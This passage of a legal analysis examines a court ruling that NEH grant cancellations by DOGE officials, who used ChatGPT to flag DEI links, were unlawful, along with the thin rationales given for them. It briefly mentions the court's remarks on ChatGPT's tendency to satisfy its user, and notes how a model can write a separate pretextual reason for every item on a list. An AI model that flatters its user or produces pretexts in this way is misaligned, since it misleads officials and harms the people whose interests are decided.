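Fox's rationales are a harder case because they existed before the letters went out. He testified that his review was meant to find more grants to put "[o]n the road to termination", and that he used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI. A reason can therefore be written before the official decision but after the real choice. A model makes this easy, since an official can have it write a separate reason for every item on a long list before announcing anything.

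A rule about timing alone would not catch that. But the Supreme Court held in 2019, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, that agencies must give "genuine justifications" for important decisions, and a one-line rationale written to fill a column might fail that standard. McMahon's final ruling didn't settle the point, because that requirement comes from the law on how courts review agencies, chiefly the Administrative Procedure Act, and the judge decided the case on other grounds without ruling on the claims under that Act.

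The government also defended the cancellations in court as a way to reward merit and reduce waste. McMahon found no evidence that Fox and Cavanaugh had compared the merit of any projects. Unlike Krafton, which gave a pretext to hide its motive, the government admitted cancelling grants over DEI and used these aims to justify it.

### What the ruling rests on

McMahon gave three grounds for the judgment. The cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because they penalised viewpoints the government disliked and grants associated with Biden. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because they singled out projects by race, religion, sex and similar traits. And DOGE had no legal authority over NEH's grants.

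None of these depends on the use of AI. Before using ChatGPT, Fox had searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and McMahon treated that list as the same kind of unlawful classification. Fox would have lost even if he had read every application himself and applied the same test. Better rationales wouldn't have helped either. McMahon writes, "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because the label alone was enough to mark a grant for cancellation.

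The court's only holding about AI is that the government is responsible for the classifications it adopts. The court didn't forbid agencies from using language models or say how carefully officials must check their output. Its remarks about ChatGPT's tendency to satisfy its user weren't needed for the result. The case leaves open how a court should treat an agency that has proper authority and a lawful criterion but uses a model that writes equally thin reasons.

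The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was still open in late August. The appeals court could reverse the judgment on a point unrelated to ChatGPT, such as the government's argument that disputes over grant money belong in a different court.
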